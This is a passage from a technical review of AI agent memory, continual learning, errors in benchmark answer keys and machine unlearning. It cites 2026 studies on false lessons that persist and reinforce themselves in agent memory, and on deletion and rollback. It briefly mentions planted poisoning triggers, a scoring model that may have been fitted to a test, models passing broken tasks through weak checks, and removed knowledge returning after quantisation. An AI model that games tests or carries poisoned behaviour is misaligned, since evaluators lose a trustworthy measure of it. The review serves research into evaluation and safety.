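| Right or wrong | 10.3% | 16 of 97 |
| Right or wrong, plus the correct actions after a failure | 17.0% | 32 of 97 |

The one-bit verdict raised success to 1.6 times the baseline, and corrections raised it to 2.6 times. With corrections, the agent solved 22 of the 84 tasks that it never solved without memory. The success rate of Claude Sonnet 5, a stronger model, rose from 24.8% to 39.7% with corrections. These averages include the first attempt, when the memory was still nearly empty. By the fourth attempt, Mistral Large with corrections solved 23 of the 97 tasks.

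The feedback was always correct, unlike the noisy verdicts that most deployed systems receive. All three researchers work for The Memory Company, whose memory system they tested, and they ran each version only once. The gain from the verdict alone is small, about 40 successes in 388 attempts compared with 25.

The larger gain from corrections calls for caution, because the agent repeated the same tasks after someone had given it the solutions. It failed 88 tasks on its first attempt and received the correct actions for each, yet it solved only 18 of the 97 tasks on its second. Most corrections therefore did not become a rule that the agent could find and apply. Those that did also helped other models. Mistral Large's success rate rose from 6.4% to 28.9% when it read Claude Sonnet 5's notes. Claude Sonnet 5 gained less from Mistral Large's notes, rising from 24.8% to 31.4%. Neither test included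 new kinds of task.

### How many stored lessons do harm

A memory can help on average and still contain many entries that make the agent worse. To find them, Huang and Ma (2026), in *Reliable Knowledge Acquisition for Continual Learning Agents*, split the contents of each memory into single claims and removed one claim at a time. The effect of a claim a in a memory A is

effect(a) = average of [score with A − score with A but without a]

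The average covers later tasks in which the agent would have seen the claim. Each comparison was repeated five times, and a claim counted as harmful only if the whole 95% confidence interval for its effect was below zero.

They applied this to four existing systems on three series of tasks: answering questions from a database, predicting survival in a set of studies, and fixing software. In Mem0, a general-purpose memory system, 12% to 13% of the claims were harmful, compared with 19% to 23% in ACE, which keeps a growing playbook, and 26% to 33% in Trace2Skill and SkillOpt, which turn past work into reusable skills. If a claim made no difference and the results followed a bell curve, it would still test as harmful about 2.5% of the time, so chance explains only a small part of these rates.

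The measure can miss a false claim that two entries repeat, because removing either entry leaves the claim in the other, and neither appears harmful. It also counts harmful claims without weighing them. On the database questions, all four systems scored higher than an agent without memory (0.060), ranging from 0.135 for ACE to 0.274 for Mem0.

Huang and Ma compared harmful claims with the work they came from and found three kinds of fault. Some claims relied on information the agent would no longer have when it used them. Others did not fit what the later tasks required, and the rest were out of date because the environment had changed.

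### Holding generalisations back

Their remedy is to treat a claim that the agent observed differently from one that it inferred. Suppose an agent inspects a database and finds that order amounts are in a column called "amount". The output of the inspection establishes this for that version of the database, so the claim enters the agent's notes at once. The claim that pending orders never count as revenue goes further than one task can show, and has to wait. Their system, RIKA, keeps a running count for every claim:

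new count = old count + supporting evidence − contradicting evidence

An observed claim needs a count of 1, and a generalisation needs 3. In most series, RIKA updates the counts after every five tasks. Support for a specific claim also counts for any more general claim it implies, but not the other way round.

One of their worked examples is the false claim that every version of a database marks finished orders as "completed". Two tasks with the first version support the claim, raising its count to 2. The database then changes, and in a third task the label is "settled", so the count falls to 1 and the agent never sees the claim. Claims on hold are kept out of the notes so that the agent can't create support for them by acting on them, as it did with tool B.

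The table compares this rule with three alternatives. A database score of 1 would mean a correct answer every time without any exploratory queries.

| Admission rule | Harmful claims, database | Harmful claims, survival | Harmful claims, software | Database score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Admit observations, hold generalisations | 3.7% | 6.2% | 5.7% | 0.281 |
| Admit everything at once | 22.1% | 16.3% | 20.1% | 0.225 |
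| Hold everything | 5.9% | 5.3% | 6.9% | 0.265 |
| Decide at random | 14.2% | 19.6% | 15.2% | 0.249 |

Waiting accounts for nearly all of the reduction in harm, since holding everything back reduced harm about as much. Letting observations through mainly gives the agent useful facts sooner.

The rule also helped other systems. On the database questions, it raised SkillOpt's score from 0.147 to 0.192 and Trace2Skill's from 0.158 to 0.224. The gains on software were smaller, at 0.006 and 0.032. Across six series of tasks, RIKA had the best combined score with each of four models. With GPT-5.4 it scored 0.232 and the next-best system scored 0.183, on a scale where 0 is the score of a fixed reference agent without memory and 1 is the highest possible reward.

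That rival simply showed the model records of past tasks. It was also the strongest alternative to RIKA, or tied for strongest, with two of the other three models. RIKA led in 14 of the 24 combinations of model and task series. Memory of any kind made Gemini-3-Flash worse at poker. It won 1.64 big blinds per hand without memory, 0.95 with RIKA, and even less with every other memory system.

### Keeping records and discarding rules

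To avoid the trouble that inferred lessons cause, an agent could keep only its records and work out fresh advice for each task. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026) built such a system, called Anti-Persistence, in *More Memory, Worse Agents*. Before a task, it retrieves up to five records of similar tasks. It can show them to the agent directly or have a model turn them into a list of useful actions, a plan, or warnings based on failures. It chooses among these options by how well each worked on similar tasks. After the task, it stores the new record and throws the advice away.

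They compared it with other kinds of memory in three text-based simulations: household chores (ALFWorld), online shopping (WebShop) and school science experiments (ScienceWorld). Each agent practised for ten rounds of 50 tasks and then faced tasks it had not practised. The table shows the success rates.

| What the agent keeps | ScienceWorld, Llama-4-Scout | ScienceWorld, Gemma-4-31B | Average over three simulations and three models |
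|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 9.4% | 44.2% | 40.6% |
| Records | 20.0% | 51.7% | 53.5% |
| Inferred rules | 18.9% | 46.7% | 49.0% |
| Records and inferred rules | 7.2% | 56.3% | 49.3% |
| Records, with temporary advice | 30.6% | 54.1% | 59.9% |

Adding stored rules to the records eliminated the benefit of memory for Llama-4-Scout on ScienceWorld. For Gemma on the same tasks, combining rules and records gave the best result, although its 2.2-point lead over temporary advice is smaller than the usual variation between runs. A stronger model may be better at ignoring bad rules, but the experiment didn't test this.

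Anti-Persistence differs from the other memories in both what it keeps and how it selects advice. A more controlled test gave agents the same kind of freshly written advice and varied only whether the system stored it afterwards. Storing it reduced success in all four settings. With Llama-4-Scout, success fell from 54.7% to 26.7% in one setting and from 46.3% to 34.0% in the other. With Qwen3-Coder-Next, it fell from 96.0% to 92.7% and from 54.0% to 47.3%.

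### How far errors reproduce themselves

Wang and colleagues (a different Wang from those cited earlier) argue that a false rule can return after it has been deleted. The agent acts on the rule, its actions stay in the record, and a model later infers the same rule from them. They call this error reproduction, but their direct evidence for it is weak.

A rule counted as suspect if tasks that retrieved it succeeded at least five percentage points less often than tasks that did not. In most of six settings, rules written from records made under a suspect rule were more often suspect than rules written from other records. The largest difference was 55 points. But some rules may look suspect only because the agent retrieves them for hard tasks, and rules written from the records of those tasks would then look suspect for the same reason. The number of rules in each group is also unavailable.

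Another of their experiments tested the immediate effect of incorrect rules on 30 tasks with everyday apps. Qwen3-Coder-Next succeeded 23% of the time without any rules, 40% with correct ones and 20% with incorrect ones. The three-point drop from no rules to incorrect ones amounts to about one task, so the main harm of incorrect rules in this test was that the model missed the improvement correct ones would have brought.

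Better evidence for a self-reinforcing loop comes from Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway*. They gave an agent ten notes about the finances of an invented company. In the main experiment, nine of the notes had one digit wrong. At each of 150 steps, the program picked eight notes at random, asked the agent for the figure and added the answer to the notes. Nothing ever left the store. If f is the current share of false notes and g is the probability that the next answer is false, the expected change in f with n notes in the store is

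(g − f) / (n + 1)

The false share therefore tends to grow whenever the agent repeats falsehoods more often than they occur in its notes. Only 3.6% of 220 runs ended with a false share between 31% and 51%, so an average over all the runs would describe almost none of them. The rest ended below or above that range, most of them with a false share above half. The outcome usually depended on the first few answers.

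When the notes concerned real facts, the models' own knowledge partly protected them. If every note was false, they repeated the falsehood 71% of the time for the facts they knew least well and 41% of the time for those they knew best. Having the program retrieve notes by similarity also changed the share of runs that ended mostly false, by as much as 50 percentage points. Chen and colleagues therefore don't claim to know how often this happens in deployed systems, many of which can also overwrite old notes.

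### What to store and when to write

An agent's memory should be built on records, because they allow later checks. *MemDoctor* (2026) reports an experiment that planted wrong values in an agent's memory. At the end of the dialogue, 80% of them were still there. The wrong values raised the failure rate by 68 percentage points when nothing else in memory supported the right answer, but by only 10 points when other records or stored images did. Records of failures are worth keeping too. *Don't Just Trust Your Memory* (2026) recommends linking each lesson to the run it came from, including failed runs, so that the agent can check the evidence before relying on the lesson.

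Records take up space, and showing the agent more of them doesn't always help. In the household simulation, Qwen3-Coder-Next succeeded 86.0% of the time when it retrieved one record, 96.0% with five and 91.3% with ten. An agent with a long history will eventually need some lessons, but it doesn't have to rewrite them after every task.

Frequent rewriting can make a model's stored lessons worse even when they are drawn from correct solutions. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, gave GPT-5.4 the correct solutions to 19 grid puzzles that it could already solve. It still solved all of them when it wrote its lessons in one pass over the whole set, but only 52.6% after ten rounds in which it revised the lessons after each puzzle. The starting figure of 100% somewhat exaggerates the damage. On 33 puzzles that the model could solve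 at least once in ten attempts, average accuracy fell from 58.5% without memory to 38.5% after ten rounds of rewriting.

The rewritten lessons were faulty because the model grouped puzzles that needed different methods, dropped the conditions under which a lesson applied, or fitted a lesson too closely to a few examples. Giving agents full control over their notes did not prevent the decline.

| Model | Accuracy without memory | Highest accuracy with memory | Accuracy after 400 steps |
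|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78% | 80% | 68% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40% | 58% | 48% |
| GLM 5.2 | 22% | 44% | 22% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28% | 40% | 18% |

Only Claude Sonnet 5 still performed better with its memory than without it at the end. A gain in the first weeks may not last, so a developer should keep comparing the agent with a copy that has no memory.

Huang and Ma's results also favour updating an agent's notes less often. Their system rebuilds the notes from its list of accepted claims after each batch of tasks. Editing the old text instead lowered the database score from 0.281 to 0.249, and updating after every task lowered it to 0.257. Batches of three to ten tasks all worked about equally well, probably because a model can more easily tell a pattern from an accident when it sees several tasks together.

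Tablan and colleagues' agent wrote to its memory only after a task had ended and it knew the verdict. If it had failed and received no correction, it could record what to avoid but not what to do instead. This kept it from storing a guess as the solution, but a chance failure could still teach it to avoid a good method. The instructions given to the lesson writer affect that risk. When Nakayashiki added a note asking the writer to judge the decision only by what the agent knew beforehand, the worse tool's share after a chance failure fell from 11.6% to 7.5%. Using a single instruction for both successes and failures, with the option of stating that nothing needed to change, reduced it to 3.1%.

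### What evidence to demand

Several tasks that support the same claim are strong evidence only if they are independent, as with the phrases that the web-reading program NELL counted. *When Not to Write Memory* (2026) lists copied observations, stale observations and observations from similar prompts among the kinds that can put a false claim into memory through repetition. The count of supporting tasks should therefore go up once per independent source, however many notes repeat the claim.

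The exact threshold matters less. In Huang and Ma's tests, the database score was 0.267 when the minimum count for generalisations was 2, and between 0.278 and 0.281 when it was 3, 4 or 5.

Agreement with existing notes is a poor substitute for outside evidence. When Chen and colleagues accepted new answers only if they agreed with the majority in the store, the false share of the store rose to 99.3% for every model, because the rule kept out corrections. Labels showing where each note came from made no difference unless they were related to whether the note was true. Verified notes helped, especially at the start. Without them, 7 of 15 runs ended with mostly false notes. Adding verified notes reduced this to 3 runs when they came first and 6 when the same number came last. A larger set of runs gave the same ranking. A person with limited time to check an agent's memory should therefore spend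 most of it in the first days.

Comparing several agents can expose errors that only one of them has made. In *Is this machine playing?* (2026), an agent in a simulated world had noted that it couldn't stack blocks reliably by placing them and should throw them instead. Erasing this belief made its towers significantly taller. Other agents in the same world had different false beliefs or none, so their notes could have revealed the mistake. This works only if the agents learned separately.

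### When to forget

RIKA deletes a claim when its count has stayed below the threshold for three updates in a row. Without deletion, the database score fell from 0.281 to 0.263. But a simple running count adjusts slowly when a well-established fact changes. A generalisation with 20 supporting observations and a threshold of 3 needs 18 contradictions before it leaves the agent's notes.

Attaching a version or date to each claim avoids much of this problem. The claim "amounts are in this column in version 1" remains true after the database changes, and it doesn't mislead anyone working with version 2. If the agent can't tell that a new version has begun, it should give recent evidence more weight than old evidence.

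When RIKA deletes a claim, it also deletes the claim's history, so if a model infers the same false claim again, the earlier contradictions no longer count against it. Keeping a short list of rejected claims, with the reasons for rejecting them, would prevent this.

### Removing a lesson and what came from it

In the two-tool example, deleting the original lesson leaves the later one in place, so the agent keeps choosing B. Removing an error properly requires knowing what each note was based on, so the system has to record this when it writes the note.

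*Forget the Lineage* (2026) describes how to remove a stored item and the notes that descend from it, using about 140 lines of code for Mem0. Whenever the model writes a note, the program links it to every message and earlier note the model could see at the time. To remove an item, the program follows these links, erases everything that descends from the item, and has the model write new summaries from the remaining sources. This also erases notes for which the model saw the item but didn't use it. Writing each note from a short stretch of conversation keeps this loss small.

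Deleting a note may not remove its content, because copies can remain elsewhere. Mem0's delete function wrote the old text of a deleted note into a separate history file. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) adds logs, cached prompts, shared memories and learned skills to the places that need checking. It warns that systems that merge many notes into one summary have often destroyed the links needed for a thorough deletion. Even without a copy, an agent may work out a deleted fact from related notes. In the tests in *MemCut* (2026), facts that could be reached through a chain of relations, such as from a person to a firm, were usually the hardest to remove.

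Most of this work is about privacy, so *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind* (2026) defines deletion to include every message derived from the deleted content. Correcting an error can be more selective. The record of the night when tool B worked is true and can stay, marked to show that the agent was following a bad lesson. The later lesson should be deleted unless other records support it.

Correcting a false lesson may also work better than deleting it. *Beyond Self-Reflection* (2026) tested an agent on retail tasks in which it retrieved a lesson that people had confirmed to be wrong. The agent made the corresponding error in 50% of 60 runs with the lesson, 30% without it and 20% with a corrected version. Its success rates were 40%, 55% and 65%. The difference between deleting and correcting could be due to chance in a test of this size. But the agent sometimes made the error even without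 the lesson, so the lesson was not the only cause, and a correction can also address mistakes that the model would make by itself.

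## Testing a system when the tests contain errors too

An assessor checks whether a system has learned something false by comparing its answers with an answer key, but the people and programs that write answer keys also make mistakes.

### What a wrong key does to a score

Suppose a test has 1,000 multiple-choice questions and the key is wrong for 40 of them, or 4%. A system that answers every question correctly scores 96%. *Jais 3* (2026), which describes an Arabic language model, cites the same ceiling for ArabicMMLU, a test of general knowledge in Arabic. In general,

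score = (1 − e) × a + e × m

Here e is the share of questions with a wrong key, a is the system's accuracy on the others, and m is the share of wrongly keyed questions on which the system gives the same wrong answer as the key.

| System | Right, of 960 with a correct key | Same mistake as the key, of 40 | Score | Truly right, of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A makes no mistakes | 960 | 0 | 96% | 1,000 |
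| B makes a few scattered mistakes | 940 | 0 | 94% | 980 |
| C shares most of the key's mistakes | 930 | 30 | 96% | 940 |

C ties with the perfect system and beats B by two points, although it is right on 40 fewer questions than B.

If the errors in the answer key are random, systems rarely repeat them. With four options per question, a system that is wrong 3% of the time would match about 1% of the key's wrong answers by chance. The errors then lower every good system's score by nearly the same amount and hardly affect the ranking. If the errors are common misconceptions, some systems will share them and others won't. With 4% of the key wrong, this difference alone can give one system a lead of up to four points, so safely ranking two good systems that are closer than that requires checking the questions. A score above 96% would be a warning sign, because a system can reach it only by repeating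 some of the key's mistakes.

### Audits of well-known tests

Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, examined ten widely used test sets of images, text and audio. They used confident learning to flag suspicious labels, then asked online workers to check them, or a sample of them in the largest sets. The workers confirmed about half of the suspected errors. On average, at least 3.3% of the labels in a test set were wrong, ranging from 0.15% for the handwritten digits of MNIST to 10.1% for QuickDraw, a collection of sketches.

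Correcting the labels did not change the ranking of models on the two image sets studied further. But on the mislabelled images, larger networks repeated the wrong label more often than smaller ones. The training labels came from much the same process as the test labels, so the larger networks had probably learned to reproduce its regular errors, as system C did. When the prevalence of mislabelled images in the ImageNet test rose by just 6%, the small network ResNet-18 beat the larger ResNet-50 on the corrected labels, so a developer who saw only the original labels could have chosen the worse network.

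Confident learning's failure to detect consistent errors was a problem in *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026), an audit of a collection of scanned documents whose labels were often wrong in the same way. Seven people spent about two years reviewing the labels. The paper recommends also testing models that were never trained on the collection. When the auditors removed identification codes from the pages, four such models became slightly more accurate, whereas every model trained on the collection became less accurate, evidently because it had been using the codes as a shortcut.

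Recent audits of harder tests have found far more errors. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* recommended a newer programming test, SWE-Bench Pro. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* withdrew that advice and estimated that about 30% of the newer test's tasks are broken. Some tasks have checks that require details the instructions never mention, so good programs fail. Others have checks so weak that incomplete programs pass. The best models passed 80.3% of the 731 public tasks, so if 30% are broken, they must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. They may have guessed an unwritten requirement, remembered the original solution or benefited from weak checks.

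Mathematicians wrote and vetted the problems in FrontierMath, but Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reports that an AI-assisted review flagged fatal errors in about a third of them. After people checked the results, *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42% of the test.

### Physics answers that were right after all

In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) had physicists sort 308 problem cases from six tests. The physicists blamed the question or its reference answer in 194 cases, the grader in 95 and the model in 19. In one case, the model gave the tension in a rope as P/(3√6), and the grader gave it no credit because the reference answer was written in the equivalent form √6P/18.

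The table shows how GPT-5.6-Sol's score changed on four of the tests.

| Test | Questions before and after | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| PHYBench | 100, then 87 | 26.5% | 90.2% |
| HLE-Physics | 202, then 116 | 47.3% | 78.7% |
| CMT-Benchmark | 50, then 49 | 61.0% | 87.2% |
| CritPt | 70, then 54 | 32.3% | 87.5% |

The scores before and after come from different sets of questions, and the choice of questions favoured GPT-5.6-Sol. On PHYBench, HLE-Physics and two other tests, the physicists reviewed only questions that this model had failed on every attempt in a separate run, and they removed the flawed ones. Flawed questions that had given it undeserved credit stayed in. On PHYBench this can't explain a rise of 64 points, since the physicists removed only 13 questions. But it could easily explain why GPT-5.6-Sol moved from last place among three models to first, 0.3 points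 ahead of Gemini 3.1 Pro. *Jais 3* reports the same limitation in its own audit, which can't detect a faulty question that every chosen model answers "correctly".

*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collected 50 unpublished calculations from researchers in theoretical physics. GPT-6 Astra at first seemed to have made several mistakes. When the experts looked again, they found subtle errors in their own solutions, and in each of these cases the model's answer was right. Its final score was 49 out of 50. After the last runs, Chandra and colleagues also found two questions that left a convention unspecified, and they changed the grading to accept each convention the agents had used.

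Checking only the disagreements is less risky here than in a multiple-choice test. The answers are numbers that are hard to guess, so when an expert and a model independently reach the same one, it is very probably right. The main exception is a mistake that both took from the same published paper. Some of the experts used AI tools to solve their problems, which makes agreement slightly weaker evidence.

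### Letting many models point to the wrong keys

Experts can't recheck every question in a large test. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, choose which ones to recheck by comparing the answers of 114 models to about 21,000 questions. On a sound question, stronger models agree with the key more often than weaker ones. If they agree less often, the key is probably wrong. The chance that a model of ability θ agrees with the key is

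c + (d − c) × σ(a(θ − b))

where σ is a curve that rises from 0 to 1. For each question, b is its difficulty, a is how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones, and c and d are the chances of agreement at very low and very high ability. Land and Bikel fit each question twice, once with d set to 1 and once with d set to 0. They flag the question if the second fit, in which agreement falls as ability rises, explains the answers better.

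Of the 200 most suspicious questions, 95% had a wrong key, according to a language model that combined the assessments of several others. The true figure could therefore be somewhat different. The method also depends on strong models answering correctly. If they give the same wrong answer as the key, the question looks sound.

Known wrong answer keys can help identify models that may have been fitted to a test. In tests of preferred answers, one model in the study, built to score other models' answers, agreed with 78% of the wrong keys, compared with 38% for similar models. It may have trained on the test questions, or its developers may have tuned it too closely to such tests.

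How many errors an audit finds also depends on how strict it is. *First-Order In-Context Shapley* (2026) reports an audit of 450 suspicious pairs of answers in a test of human preferences. With one language model as arbitrator, the audit found 191 wrong labels. It found 118 when at least two of three arbitrators had to agree, and 38 when all three had to agree.

### A small set that experts have checked

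An assessor needs some questions with reliable answers. Two experts should answer each one independently, without seeing the existing key, and discuss any disagreement. The questions should be a random sample, including ones that current systems pass, and nobody should use them for training.

With 400 questions, a score of 96% has a margin of error of about two points, which is too wide to tell two good systems apart. A more sensitive method compares the systems only on the questions that exactly one of them gets right. Suppose there are 20 such questions, and the first system is right on 15 and the second on 5. If the systems were equally good, a split at least this uneven would happen about 4% of the time.

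Comparing two systems on the same questions makes a larger, unchecked test more useful. A random error in the answer key usually makes both systems look wrong, so it does not affect the difference between their scores. Experts then have to check only the questions on which the systems differ.

### Injecting known errors

The most direct way to learn what errors do to a system is to add some on purpose:

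1. Start with training data that contain few errors, such as invented facts or records that experts have checked.
2. Make copies in which 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 40% of the answers are wrong. In one series, choose each wrong answer at random. In a second, apply a single false rule.
3. Make a third series that deletes the same number of answers without replacing them. This shows how much of any loss is due to having fewer correct examples.
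4. Train the same model on every copy and test it on the expert-checked questions.
5. For each series, plot the share of right answers against the error rate. On a second plot, show how often the model repeats the injected error.

If the model has seen each fact many times and always gives its most probable answer, the first curve should stay fairly flat for random errors but drop steeply for a false rule once about half of the answers are wrong. A "random" series that drops at the same point probably contains a pattern that the assessor overlooked. The plots can also show whether a particular model can learn a complicated false rule. Krestnikov's experiments showed that this can't be judged from the rule alone.

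Most real data already contain errors, so a curve plotting accuracy against error rate doesn't start at zero errors. Suppose the data already have about 5% errors, and adding another 5% of the same kind lowers accuracy by one point. If the curve is roughly straight in this range, the existing errors have probably lowered accuracy by about one point too. Planted triggers need a separate experiment that varies the number of bad documents, because Souly and colleagues found that the number mattered more than the share.

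The same procedure can show how errors in a test's answer key affect its results. An assessor can corrupt 1%, 4% or 10% of an expert-checked key, at random or by a rule, and see when the ranking of several known systems changes.

### Single questions, rare subjects and repeated runs

*Jais 3* cites an estimate that 6.49% of the questions in MMLU, a widely used general test, contain errors, and that allowing for them can change the ranking of models in the worst-affected subjects. Assessors should keep each answer as well as the average score, since the average can rise while a system starts failing problems it used to solve. Rare subjects need questions of their own. Thirty questions on a subject are too few for a firm conclusion, because a system that answers them all correctly could still be wrong about 10% of the time.

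Repeated runs show how much of a difference is due to chance. Suppose training the same model with different random seeds changes its score by about one point either way. With five seeds for each of two data sets, a difference of less than about 1.5 points between the average scores could easily be luck. A model's answers also vary between attempts. After the corrections to HLE-Physics, Ansari and colleagues found that GPT-5.6-Sol was right in 78.7% of its attempts but solved 91.4% of the questions at least once in four tries. Chandra and colleagues ran each agent only once, so the gap between GPT-6 Astra's 49 problems and Claude Opus 5.5's 46 is weak evidence that GPT-6 Astra is better. More runs don't help with errors in the answer key, which affect every run in the same way.

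### What to retest when a system keeps learning

Teaching a model something new can damage what it learned before. *Continual Learning in Transition* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviews evidence that a series of updates can weaken a model's factual knowledge, reasoning, reading comprehension, obedience to instructions and safety training. Each of these needs testing after every update, even an unrelated one. Some of the loss may be easy to reverse, because the model still has the knowledge but no longer applies it to the old task.

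Assessors also have to check that the system is really learning. *Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) provides six series of problems for this, which Huang and Ma also used to test agents' memories. In one series, an agent answers 40 questions about a database of product reviews. The database has obscure table names, and some prices are in cents and others in dollars. The agent can make up to 15 exploratory queries per question and scores higher if it needs fewer. Halfway through, the table names and some formats change, so part of what the agent has learned becomes false.

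A model must have room to improve when it starts each series. The problems must share a structure that the model couldn't know from pretraining, and feedback on early problems must help with later ones. A series of ordinary test questions wouldn't work, because test writers try to make questions independent of one another. Two of the researchers and two or three outside experts reviewed each series.

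The system attempts every problem both with its accumulated experience and from a fresh start. The result is a normalised gain:

(score with experience − score without) / (maximum score − score without)

If the maximum score is 1, a system that improves from 0.2 to 0.5 achieves 37.5% of the possible gain, while one that improves from 0.70 to 0.75 achieves only 17%, though it performs better. An assessor therefore needs both the gain and the final score.

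Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the largest gain, 25.4%, when it could see the full record of its earlier work. With a notepad instead, it gained 18.2%. On a series about disease studies, hardly any system learned anything, and the systems seemed to be misled by coincidences in the data. Agents often kept early false beliefs even after feedback contradicted them.

Each series has only tens of problems, and none of the systems tested changed its model's weights, so the results are a poor guide to months of use or repeated retraining. Other tests follow a similar plan. *ContinualSkillBench* (2026) compares results on 100 tasks done in sequence with results on the same tasks done separately. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) has 120 series from 89 professional roles and grades the work against 16,125 criteria written by people, some of which are presumably wrong. *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch*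 (2026) applies the idea to machine-learning research. An assessor who expects unreliable feedback in use can rerun any of these series and falsify a known share of the feedback.

### When to stop updating

Before updates begin, a developer should decide what result will stop them. One approach is to compare each new version with the last accepted one on the expert-checked questions, counting the questions that only the old version gets right and those that only the new version gets right.

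The threshold has to allow for repeated testing. If a check gives a false alarm 5% of the time, 50 harmless updates have a 92% chance of setting off at least one. Lowering the false alarm rate to 0.1% per check reduces that chance to 5%. When the two versions differ on 20 questions, this stricter threshold stops the updates only if the new version is wrong on at least 18 of those questions.

Such a strict rule misses small losses, so two thresholds make sense. Crossing the lower one pauses updates while a person looks at the lost questions, and crossing the higher one automatically restores the previous version. A single confirmed answer that could seriously harm someone should stop updates, whatever the average. A developer could also judge each batch of training data as Huang and Ma judged memory entries, by checking whether the whole confidence interval for its effect is below zero, using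 a wider interval if there are many batches.

Small losses can also add up without crossing either threshold. If each of ten updates lowers the score by half a point, the total loss is five points, though no single comparison may have looked alarming. Each version therefore also needs to be compared with the original.

### Going back to an earlier version

Restoring an earlier version is the surest way to undo a change to the weights, if the developer saved that version and a record of the data used in each update. Suppose a system has had ten weekly updates, and someone discovers that the fourth used bad data. Restoring the third version removes the error, but also removes the six good updates that followed it. The developer can repeat those six, but if their data include the system's own answers, some of those answers may contain the error. The record should therefore show which version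 produced each answer. Restoring the weights doesn't change an agent's stored notes, so they need to be checked separately.

If the error came from pretraining, there may be no earlier version of the model without it. Retraining without the bad data is an exact remedy, but *The Unseen Threat* (2026) points out that this is often too expensive. Researchers have therefore looked for cheaper ways to remove the influence of particular data from a finished model, an approach called machine unlearning.

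Sangyeon Yoon, Yeachan Jun and Albert No propose a strict standard in *Position* (2026; not the *Position* on harmless preferences cited earlier), under which removing the influence of bad data succeeds only if the result is practically indistinguishable from a model trained without that data. A model trained without it might still repeat a falsehood that also appears elsewhere in its training data. Many tests instead check only whether the model stops giving a particular answer, which it can do by refusing to answer.

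### Whether removal lasts

Removing the influence of mislabelled training points can work perfectly on small problems. *Learning to Unlearn* (2026) describes simple classifiers trained on artificial data in which a straight line could separate the two classes. Mislabelled points lowered the classifiers' accuracy, and removing those points' influence brought it back to 100%, but the researchers knew exactly which points were mislabelled.

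Language models often recover material that seemed to have been removed. In *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026), models treated with three common unlearning methods quickly relearned the removed material when trained on it again. A newer method slowed the relearning, but not as much as full retraining did. Any model can learn material it is shown, so full retraining is a necessary comparison. Relearning faster than a fully retrained model suggests that much of the material was still there.

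Compression can bring removed material back without further training. Developers often store a model's weights with fewer digits to save memory. Four bits per weight allow only 16 values. If neighbouring values are 0.1 apart, 0.31 and 0.34 both become 0.3, so if a removal method changed one into the other, that change is lost. *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026) gives this as the reason removal often fails at four bits but mostly survives at eight. One method that makes larger changes did survive at four bits, but such methods can badly damage the rest of the model.

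The evidence on newer methods is mixed. *Forgetting Only What Matters* (2026) also found that removal was generally weaker at four bits than at eight. In *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026), compression to four bits raised a model's score for knowledge of removed news articles by 9.4 points, to 28.8, but lowered its score for removed books by 5.4 points. *KUDA* (2026) reports no consistent recovery at four or eight bits. Each result comes from the method's own developers.

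A developer who relies on removal should therefore test the model in the compressed form that people will use, with reworded questions and questions in other languages, and again after any further training. Retraining a large model without the errors, to have a version for comparison, is usually too expensive. The error-injection experiments allow this comparison on a smaller scale, because they produce one model trained with known errors and another trained without them. The developer can apply the removal method to the first and measure how closely it then matches the second.
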